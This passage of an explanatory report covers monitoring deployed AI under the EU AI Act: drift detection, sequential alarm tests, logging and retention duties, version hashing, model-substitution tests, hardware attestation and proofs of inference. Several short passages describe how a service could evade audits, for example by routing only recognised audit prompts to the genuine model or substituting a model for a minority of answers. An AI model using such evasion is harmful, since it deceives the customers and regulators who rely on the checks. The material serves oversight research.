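D is at least 0.17. If both samples came from the same distribution, D would exceed 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only about 5% of the time, where n and m are the sample sizes. Here that limit is 0.074, so the test raises an alarm.

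The alarm is correct, since warehouse applicants do write shorter CVs, but it doesn't show whether the tool misjudges short CVs. Larger samples make this problem worse. With 100,000 CVs on each side, the limit falls to 0.006, and a gap of one percentage point would trigger an alarm. A provider that tests 40 features every week at the 5% level should also expect two false alarms a week when nothing has changed.

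Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should react to harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. In one of their simulated examples, two classes of points barely overlap, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test on the inputs would detect this change, but by their formula the error rate rises only about one percentage point, from 2% to 3%. When the classes lie closer together, raising one class's share from 25% to 75% doubles the error rate from 13% to 26%.

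People are not good at telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then blurred the digits, moved them within the frame or drew zigzags over them. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the classifier, although a human viewer would arguably find that the mildest change.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

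When the employer replaced its warehouse software, experience with the old package stopped being an advantage. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants list the old package, the tool flags all of them as suitable, and the share who really are suitable falls from 80% to 40%. The tool's errors in this group rise from 40 to 120, which adds 8 percentage points to its overall error rate. But the applicants send the same CVs as they would have otherwise, and the tool gives them the same scores with the same confidence. Any statistic computed from the CVs and scores therefore has the same value whether or not the drift has happened.

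Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the full distribution of inputs and correct answers in the audit, and the full distribution of inputs today, could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy today only if some assumption about the shift determined today's P(y | x), the chance of each answer for a given input.

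Even a visible change in the inputs can have several explanations. In the earlier example of label shift, the tool had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flagged 240 of every 1,000 applicants. Suppose it now flags 135. Two explanations fit that number equally well:

| Out of 1,000 applications | Fewer suitable people apply (label shift) | The mix of CVs has changed (covariate shift) |
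|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 135 |
| Flagged and suitable | 40 | 90 |
| Suitable but missed | 10 | 46 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 67% |
| Error rate | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The covariate-shift column assumes that flagged applicants are as likely to be suitable as before, and that the same is true of unflagged applicants. A recruiter should treat the flags very differently under covariate shift and label shift, but cannot tell from the number of flags which has occurred. Garg and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which any method that is right under label shift is wrong under covariate shift. A provider that wants to estimate accuracy without outcomes therefore has to decide which kind of shift it believes has occurred.

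### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence, the method Garg and colleagues propose, implicitly involves such a choice. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. The provider takes labelled cases from the audit and finds the confidence level t at which the share of cases below t equals the error rate. The provider then estimates the current error rate as the share of live cases below t.

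The CV tool got 80 of 1,000 test cases wrong, so t would be set just above the confidence of its 80th least confident answer, say at 0.62. If 130 of the next 1,000 applications fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 13%. The estimate is accurate if the number of answers below t still equals the number of wrong answers when the cases change, even if they are not the same answers. The researchers acknowledge that the correct threshold for the new cases may in principle differ.

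The estimates were compared with the true accuracy on many datasets. The simplest alternative uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points, after the models' confidence was adjusted on the original data.

| Data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs from new sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
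| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

An estimate within two or three points would be accurate enough to catch the CV tool's rise from 8% to 13%. But warehouse applicants are a new subgroup, and the method did worst on new subgroups. An average error of 11 points would hide a five-point rise. The threshold is also specific to one version of the model, so a provider that switches to a new language model has to find a new threshold from labelled cases before it can trust the estimate again.

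### Raising an alarm when errors rise

Monitoring the error rate avoids these assumptions but requires outcomes. Repeated checks also raise the risk of false alarms, because ordinary statistical tests assume that someone looks at the data only once. A provider that tests each week's new applications at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas show the same effect for a provider that keeps adding data to the same dataset and retesting it. They also show that the usual correction, which divides the 5% among all the checks, makes the test much less sensitive.

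A sequential test allows continuous checking. One way to build it is to treat monitoring as a betting game, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also takes. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on every case that the tool will get it wrong. The stake grows by a factor of 1.9 when the tool errs and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 when it does not. If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is

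0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1,

so the game is fair, and at any lower error rate the monitor loses on average. A standard theorem, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the stake in such a game ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% for as long as the game lasts. If the error rate is really 20%, the stake usually gets there after 70 or 80 outcomes.

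The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas compares live errors with the audited level, which is itself only an estimate. They compute an upper bound U₀ on the audited error rate and a lower bound Lₜ on the average live error rate after t outcomes. The lower bound must hold at every t simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is a margin that the provider tolerates. If the true rate never exceeds the audited rate by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. The cases may go on drifting during the test, and outcomes may arrive late and in batches.

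For the CV tool, the size of the audit limits what the monitor can detect after release. With 80 errors in 1,000 cases, the simplest formula (Hoeffding's inequality, at 97.5% confidence) puts U₀ at 12.3%. A margin of 2 points raises the alarm line to 14.3%, so the monitor would probably never react to a true error rate of 13%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter formulas, which in their simulation added about 2.5 points for an audit of 1,000 cases. That would lower the line to 12.5%, but the monitor would still need more than 12,000 outcomes to establish that 13% is above it. With 10,000 audited cases, even the simple formula gives a line of 11.4%, and the monitor would need somewhat more than 1,000 outcomes.

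Averaging over the whole period creates another delay. Suppose the tool runs for 1,000 cases at its audited rate of 8% and then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 200 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and reacting to the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee. False alarms will eventually happen, and the guarantee covers only the average time before one, which is at least 1/δ cases if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ.

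### Working with few outcomes, or none

Later research has tried to reduce the number of outcomes a monitor needs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that guesses the right answer for cases without a known outcome, then corrects for its mistakes using cases with one. Suppose the second model's guesses imply that the CV tool is wrong on 18% of 1,500 recent applications. On 100 applications with known outcomes, the guesses imply an error rate of 17%, but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 18 + (12 − 17) = 13%. Because of this correction, the limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is, though an inaccurate one makes the monitor slower.

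In their test on a language model answering questions, the monitor received one known outcome and 15 cases without known outcomes at each step. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the known outcomes raised the alarm at about step 530. The new method raised it at about step 500, or 450 with the strongest second model. This gain is modest, and by default the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarm further. At step 500, the new method's alarm came 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit, which required 220 more known outcomes. A recruiter who makes two hires a week from 20 applications would need more than two years to collect that many.

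*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes how to detect harmful shift without live outcomes. The method trains a second model to predict where the main model will make large errors, and uses labelled data to set a threshold above which most of the second model's warnings are correct. In live use, it tracks the share of cases above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share has clearly increased. The limit on false alarms assumes that false warnings do not become more common than in the labelled data. The method cannot detect concept drift, because the second model uses only inputs.

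None of these three teams monitored a live system, but Amoukou and colleagues came closest by using naturally occurring shifts. They trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then ran each model on data from the other states for 2014 to 2018, with the shift starting at case 3,300.

| | Tracking the share of likely large errors | Tracking the average predicted error |
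|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts detected | 48% | 1% |
| Alarms that were false | 1.9% | 19% |
| Average delay after the shift | 427 cases | 1,645 cases |

A delay of 427 cases is about five months for one recruiter and two weeks for ten who pool their applications. The better method still missed half of the harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts were probably too small to matter, because the study counted any increase in error as harmful. Even so, an employer should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the tool still works.

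### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Known outcomes can also mislead a monitor when treatment changes them. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents it in 60 of them. The records then show sepsis in only 40, so a monitor that checks alerts against the records would raise an alarm even though every alert was correct. The model would appear less accurate as treatment improved, and a version retrained on those records would underestimate the untreated risk of similar patients.

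The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. This may have happened in the four-system sepsis study, where alerts could prompt the orders used to identify sepsis. In hiring, where outcomes come mostly from applicants the tool ranked high, a sequential test's guarantee covers only the error rate among the people hired. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* cites an argument that an effective model should change the world it predicts. If so, shift can be a sign that the system is working.

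No statistical method can correct for this unless some cases are unaffected by the model. An employer can arrange that fairly easily by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random. A hospital would find it much harder to justify withholding alerts for a random group of patients.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. The CV tool's model stays fixed between updates, so this requirement probably does not cover it, even though the tool's rankings shape the records that the provider might use to train the next version.

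### Who must monitor under the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. For a CV tool, it does not expressly require the log to contain the score, the model version or the cut-off in force. It does not mention outcomes either, although every method that can detect concept drift depends on them.

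Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for hiring, where an employer may need a year to judge a new employee. A provider that deleted its logs after six months could no longer match the employee's performance to the system's score. Because the period must suit the system's purpose, hiring logs arguably have to be kept longer. By comparison, the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

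Article 26(5), in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of its instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. The underlying EU definition of such a risk covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A rise in the error rate from 8% to 13% might not qualify, but evidence that the tool ranks older applicants lower could well qualify.

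Such evidence could also point to a "serious incident", which includes infringements of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, and the provider generally has 15 days to inform the authorities. Until then, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by replacing the faulty version without preserving it.

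Article 26(4), which makes deployers responsible for the input data they control, is workable only with some form of drift detection. The employer cannot judge whether its applications are representative without something to compare them with. Article 13 requires the instructions to include, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data or relevant information about the test data.

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing its interaction with other AI systems, such as the hospital systems that pass risk scores to one another. The provider must set out its approach in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template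 for the plan by 2 February 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools.

If a provider has reason to consider that its system no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities.

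### Where information can stop

No single company holds all the data that these methods need. The provider has the 2028 test set and the tool's results on it, while the employer has the current applications and learns how its hires perform. Comparing inputs requires data from both, as does a sequential test against the audited error rate. But Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) leaves the employer to judge what is relevant. An employer that finds its shortlists a little worse than last year's has no clear duty to tell the provider.

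The evidence can also be split between parties, depending on who controls the logs. The provider probably controls them if it hosts the tool, while the employer controls them if the tool runs on the employer's computers. In the second case, Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The vendor of the rented language model may hold some records too. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, so the provider can use that contract to secure those records.

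Deployers may also not hear about drift that the provider knows of. Article 20 requires the provider to inform them when it considers the system non-compliant, but a drop in accuracy does not by itself trigger that duty. If one employer reports that the tool handles warehouse applicants badly, the provider might conclude that the employer used it outside its intended purpose, and that other deployers need not be warned. The employer might not have to suspend use either, because Article 26(5) ties that duty to use in accordance with the instructions, although using the tool for other jobs would breach the separate duty to follow them.

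Even a timely drift alarm may reach only the employer's IT department, and no provision expressly requires that it reach the recruiter. The best legal argument for such a requirement rests on Article 14(4)(a), under which the overseer must be able to monitor the system and detect unexpected performance. A provider could satisfy it by showing the alarm on the same screen as the ranking, with a note on which applications to read more carefully.

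Providers can close part of the gap without employers sharing any CVs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only the cumulative shares from the 2028 test set, which the provider could publish in the instructions. Each employer could then compare its own applications with them. Outcomes are harder to share because they are personal data about employees, but an employer could report the number of errors by type of vacancy instead of individual records.

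### The draft logging standard

A European standard could specify what the logs should contain. The draft, prEN 18229-1, comes from the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules for hiring tools apply. According to its title page, the draft is not yet a European standard and may change without notice.

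The draft ties logging to the audited version more directly than Article 12 does. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. For the CV tool, that should mean recording at least the model version and the type of vacancy. Separate clauses in the draft cover events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for post-market monitoring and events that help deployers monitor operation.

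The draft's examples of events include changes in inputs, data quality and prediction accuracy. A system can log changes in its inputs automatically, but it can log a change in accuracy only if somebody supplies outcomes or an estimate of them. The employer, as the deployer, has the outcomes, but this draft, like the one on human oversight, is not written mainly for deployers.

The draft may also lengthen the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Providers would have to base the level of traceability on the hazards they have identified. Where the possible harm is irreversible, they would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If a wrongly rejected application counts as irreversible harm, the provider of the CV tool would have to keep its logs for as long as it might take to discover the error. That could be years for an applicant who never saw the ranking.

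## Checking that the running system is the audited version

Logs can show that a running system matches the audited version only if someone has recorded exactly what that version was. A version number is not enough, because the provider decides when to change it and can use "version 4.2" for two systems with different prompts.

### What a version record contains

The provider has to record the audited weights, prompt, safeguards and cut-off score, along with some details of their environment, so that it can later recognise that combination.

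| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every file of the provider's own model, including its number format |
| Rented model | The vendor's exact dated name, the company serving it and the dates of use |
| Code | The tool's own program and the software libraries it relies on |
| Prompts and tools | The full text, including templates and examples |
| Safeguards | The filters' version and rules |
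| Thresholds | The cut-off score, for each employer that can set its own |
| Data sources | A dated copy of whatever the tool looks up, such as job descriptions |
| Serving settings | Randomness of the output, reasoning mode, length limits |

Serving settings are easy to overlook, but they can affect a model's behaviour more than small changes to its weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. In three of them, the agent's behaviour was further from the default than the behaviour of three altered copies of the model, one of which no longer refused harmful requests. The paper proposes including the permitted configurations in a provider's claims about its model. An audit report could likewise list the settings that its results cover.

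### What a hash fixes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If H is the hash function, the provider can hash every part of the system, list the results and hash the list:

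v = H( H(w), H(p), H(s), H(t), … )

The auditor prints v and the list in the report. Anyone who later has the files can repeat the calculation. If the result differs from v, some part has changed, and the list shows which one. The hash does not show how much the change matters, since correcting a typing error and replacing the language model both produce a new v.

A hash identifies files, but the customer of an online service never receives the files. The CV tool only sends text to the model vendor and gets text back. The vendor could publish a hash of its weights, but this would not prove that those weights produced the reply. The customer also can't rely on checking that replies match those of the audited version, because the same model can give different replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services and to local copies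 of the same models, with random sampling switched off, and the replies never matched exactly. One reason is that services process many requests together, and what else is in the batch slightly changes the rounding.

A system running the audited weights can also give bad answers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude for weeks before the company noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Checking the hash of the weights would not have revealed these bugs.

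### Dated snapshots and their withdrawal

Vendors sell fixed versions of their models under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. To test how stable such services are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities for the first token of each reply, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible word or word fragment. The log probabilities fluctuate, so the test compares averages over successive 24-hour windows.

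The test flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 services, but none on OpenAI's 19, which included the dated GPT-4o snapshot. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, which many companies host. The test does not distinguish a change to the model from a change to the hardware alone, and the companies did not clear this up. Two declined to share details, and two never replied. The method costs about $0.14 a year per service, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return. The results give the provider of the CV tool a modest reason to rent a dated snapshot from the model's developer or to host an open model itself.

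A snapshot lasts only until the vendor withdraws it, and the old name may keep working afterwards. A 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detected model changes using only the text of the replies. It used prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model alters which word is more likely. Within 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. The company listed this in its public changelog, but software that kept requesting the old name still received replies, now from the new model.

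When a vendor announces that it will withdraw the audited snapshot, the employer usually depends on the provider to act, because the provider holds the contract with the vendor. The most useful step is to run the old and new snapshots on the 2028 test set and on recent applications while both are available, and to save all the outputs. After the withdrawal, nobody can run the old version on new applications, so the effect of the update can't be separated from later drift.

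The employer can ask in its own contract for advance notice, the results of that comparison and a period in which it can still choose the old version. If the provider cannot supply the results in time, the employer can have recruiters read applications without the tool until the results arrive. A provider that uses an open model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

### Model Equality Testing

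An outsider who cannot see the files can still test whether a service behaves like the stated model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by comparing samples from the service with samples from a trusted reference copy of the model.

1. The auditor picks a task. The main one consisted of 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten continuations per snippet from each source, each up to 50 tokens long.
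3. The auditor measures the similarity of two continuations by the share of positions at which they have the same token.
4. From these similarities, the auditor computes a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy:

   distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

5. To see whether the distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

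For example, suppose two continuations match at 30% of positions on average when both come from the reference set, 36% when both come from the service's set, and 28% when one comes from each. The distance is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.10. If the same model in the same configuration produced both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to 0.

In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing half-precision weights from full-precision ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were programming exercises and the test used Wikipedia text.

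Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the services from Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and reports that the company did not see the work before publication.

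A flag means that the system's replies differ from the reference, which doesn't establish deception or harm. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far services differed in accuracy on programming tasks. The test also needs a trusted reference. Nobody outside the vendor has one for a closed model, but earlier replies from the same service can be used instead. The provider of the CV tool could therefore save a few hundred replies to fixed prompts on the day of the audit and compare new replies with them every month.

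### Partial substitution and false accusations

A service that uses a different model for only some of its answers is much harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the genuine one, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. A dishonest company could recognise audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning taught a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

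Companies choose their own sampling settings and system prompts, so later tests also have to allow for legitimate differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts for these choices, then counts individual replies that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services.

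The remaining three settings matter most for updates, because the substitute in each was the previous release of the same model. The test caught it 42%, 33% and 0% of the time. The test therefore works better against a fraudulent reseller than against a service that quietly serves a neighbouring version. It also requires the claimed model's weights.

Lu and colleagues found that three existing tests, including Model Equality Testing, flagged an honest service as fraudulent every time it had only switched reasoning off. Their own tests got worse with more data when they compared the service with a single default configuration. When they instead checked whether any one permitted configuration could explain all the evidence, false positives fell from 68.6% to 1.4%. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by identifying a model from the tools it chooses. Its method rejected all 630 mismatched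 pairs of models it was tried on, but it also flagged some honest services in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

Substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 services from three resellers that promise access to well-known models, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers point out that a pass covers only the period of the test. A provider that buys directly from a developer faces less risk of substitution.

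These tests are of little use to the employer, which reaches the language model only through the CV tool. As a simpler check, it could write 25 invented CVs, record the tool's scores for them on the day it accepts the system, and resubmit the CVs each month. If an update changed 12% of scores, about the share of medical answers that differed between the two GPT-4 versions, the chance that all 25 scores would stay the same is 0.88²⁵, or about 4%. This assumes that the tool always gives the same CV the same score. If it does not, the employer first has to record how much the scores normally vary.

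### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can link a reply to the model file that produced it, which a hash alone cannot do. Some recent processors contain an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator cannot alter from outside. When software starts there, the chip computes a hash of the code, which can also cover the model weights, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can compare the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the one in the audit report.

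The protection and checks slow the system moderately. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 processor with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a full check of the main and graphics processors took about 1.2 seconds. *PAL\*M* (2026) reports that attesting a single prompt on three small models added 43% to 64% to the running time, but attesting a whole session added 4% to 11%.

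Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the operator, and the operator has to agree to offer it. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the protection depends on particular graphics processors and does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Cai and colleagues note that customers also need to know the correct hash, which requires open serving software and some way of verifying the model's hash. The employer could use an attestation to confirm that the 2028 version is running, but not whether that version still suits the employer's applicants.

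### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The operator publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. For each reply, the operator computes a proof that those weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it takes far more computation than generating the reply.

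*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects current proving times. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, which makes it 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a better processor. With a model of that size, a proof for a 2,000-token application would take 31 to 48 seconds, compared with about half an hour at zkLLM's rate. But Sable does not yet hide the weights, so the owner of a closed model could not use it.

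Another approach is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes revealing only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation then takes about 6 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of the same model. Song checks a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass, although Song argues that common forms of cheating would exceed that limit. A proof still took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

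Song also objects that most proof systems cover a simplified, whole-number version of the model, while the service runs a version with ordinary rounding. An audit of the running version would then cover a slightly different system from the proof.

Even half a minute to generate a proof for each reply is too long for a chatbot. A hiring tool can take hours, so its provider could generate proofs for a sample of applications if it ran an open model itself. If the provider rents a closed model, only the vendor can generate them.

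### Staged release, parallel running and rollback

All these methods detect a change after it has happened. A provider can also introduce a new version in a way that lets the overseers prepare for it.

In a staged release, the provider gives the new version to a few customers first. Suppose the tool's customers receive 10,000 applications a week and a serious fault takes four weeks to notice. A full release would expose 40,000 applicants to the fault, while a release to 5% of customers would expose 2,000. The smaller group also produces less evidence, so a rare fault may take longer to appear. Recruiters benefit only if they know they have the new version and should read more applications themselves. The provider should also switch whole employers at a time, so that colleagues who discuss the tool are using the same version.

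Parallel running, or shadow mode, gives the overseer more information. The new version scores every real application, but the recruiter sees and acts on only the old version's scores. Suppose the two versions disagree about 80 of 1,000 applicants. If each version rates applicants as either suitable or unsuitable, exactly one is right in every disagreement. A reviewer who does not know which version gave which answer reads the 80 applications and agrees with the new version 50 times and the old one 30 times. The new version's error rate is therefore (50 − 30) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points lower, the same gain as in the earlier table, and nobody had to read the other 920 applications. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

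The 30 cases that the new version got wrong are good training material for recruiters because they show what kinds of cases to check after the switch. Comparing the two versions misses errors that both make. It also works badly for an agent that writes to candidates, because candidates never receive the shadow version's messages and so can't reply.

A rollback lets the overseers use what they had learned about the old version. It is possible only if the provider has kept every part of that version and the vendor still offers the rented model. A rollback affects only future applications, so to find and rescore the people whom the faulty version rejected, the provider needs a log of which version produced each score. Recruiters need to be told about rollbacks as well as updates.

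### What the AI Act requires

Several provisions require providers to identify their systems and keep records. The table summarises them as they stand in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act.

| Provision | What it requires | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, points 1(a) and 1(c) | The system's version and its relation to earlier versions; the versions of relevant software and any requirements for updating it | Authorities, and the notified body if there is one |
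| Annex IV, point 6 | A description of relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's lifecycle | Authorities, and the notified body if there is one |
| Annex VII, point 4.6 | Data on the notified body's certificate that identify the system | Provider, and readers of the EU database |
| Annex VIII, Section A, point 4 | The trade name and any further unambiguous reference that makes the system traceable | Readers of the EU database |
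| Article 18 | Keeping the technical documentation and related papers for ten years | Authorities |

The Act does not mention hashes or define a version. A provider could therefore register "CV Ranker 4" as its traceable reference and keep that name through many updates. Providers must keep their database entries up to date, but the required fields don't include a change history. A certificate could identify the system precisely by including a hash, but a self-assessed hiring tool has no certificate.

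Point 6 of Annex IV covers changes "made by the provider". Read literally, it does not require the provider to record a change when the vendor of the rented language model alters it without notice, or when an employer moves the cut-off score. Annex XII does not help much. It lists the information that developers of general-purpose models must give to companies building on them, including the release date and the versions of related software, but not the version of the model itself or notice of changes.

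Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. For a tool released in 2028, that period ends in 2038, so the provider might have to keep the documentation for a 2036 update for only two years, unless the update led to a new assessment that restarted the period. The duty covers only documents, so a provider can comply by keeping a complete description of the 2028 version without a working copy. Nobody could then run that version on current applications.

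None of these provisions lets the overseer see which version is running. A recruiter could look up the tool in the EU database, but would find only what the provider registered, not which version produced this morning's ranking. The employer does receive the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must describe changes the provider planned in advance, but they do not have to state which of those changes have already been made.

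The gap also affects anyone who later reviews the overseer's work. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, Phiri (2026) asks whether, six months after a clinician overrode a recommendation, a hospital could show which model version had produced it. The post contains no data, but the question also applies when a recruiter sets aside a ranking.

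As with drift alarms, the best argument for showing the version on screen comes from Article 14(4)(a), since overseers need to know whether the instructions describe the version they are using. A provider could easily print the version, the date of the last change and a link to the known differences beside each ranking. If the version label came from a hash of the loaded files, rather than a number someone has to remember to update, it would also reveal unannounced changes, except those inside the rented model.

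## When the AI Act requires a new assessment

A version label on the recruiter's screen would show that the language model changed in 2029, but not whether the provider had to repeat its 2028 conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), the provider must carry out a new assessment after any "substantial modification", as defined in Article 3(23), even if it supplies the modified system only to existing customers.

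### The definition

The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page has four elements. A change is a substantial modification only if all of them are present:

1. Somebody changes an AI system.
2. The change comes after the system's placing on the market or putting into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
4. As a result, the system's compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 "is affected", or its intended purpose is no longer the one the provider assessed.

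The Act does not define "change" or set a minimum size, so a reworded prompt is a change, as is a new language model. A changed system is compared with its initial assessment, which for the CV tool is the 2028 assessment, however many minor updates follow it.

The hardest element to judge is whether compliance "is affected". The Section 2 requirements cover much more than accuracy, so a change can be substantial even if accuracy stays the same. The definition also does not specify how much compliance must be affected, or in which direction. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, which looks at companies that build on general-purpose models, calls the definition vague and says it leaves organisations uncertain.

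On a very wide reading, any change in performance, even an improvement, affects compliance. The new model that lowered the CV tool's error rate on current applications from 15% to 13% would then need a new assessment for that reason alone. On a very narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if it makes a compliant system non-compliant. But a provider has to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system anyway, so new assessments would have little purpose.

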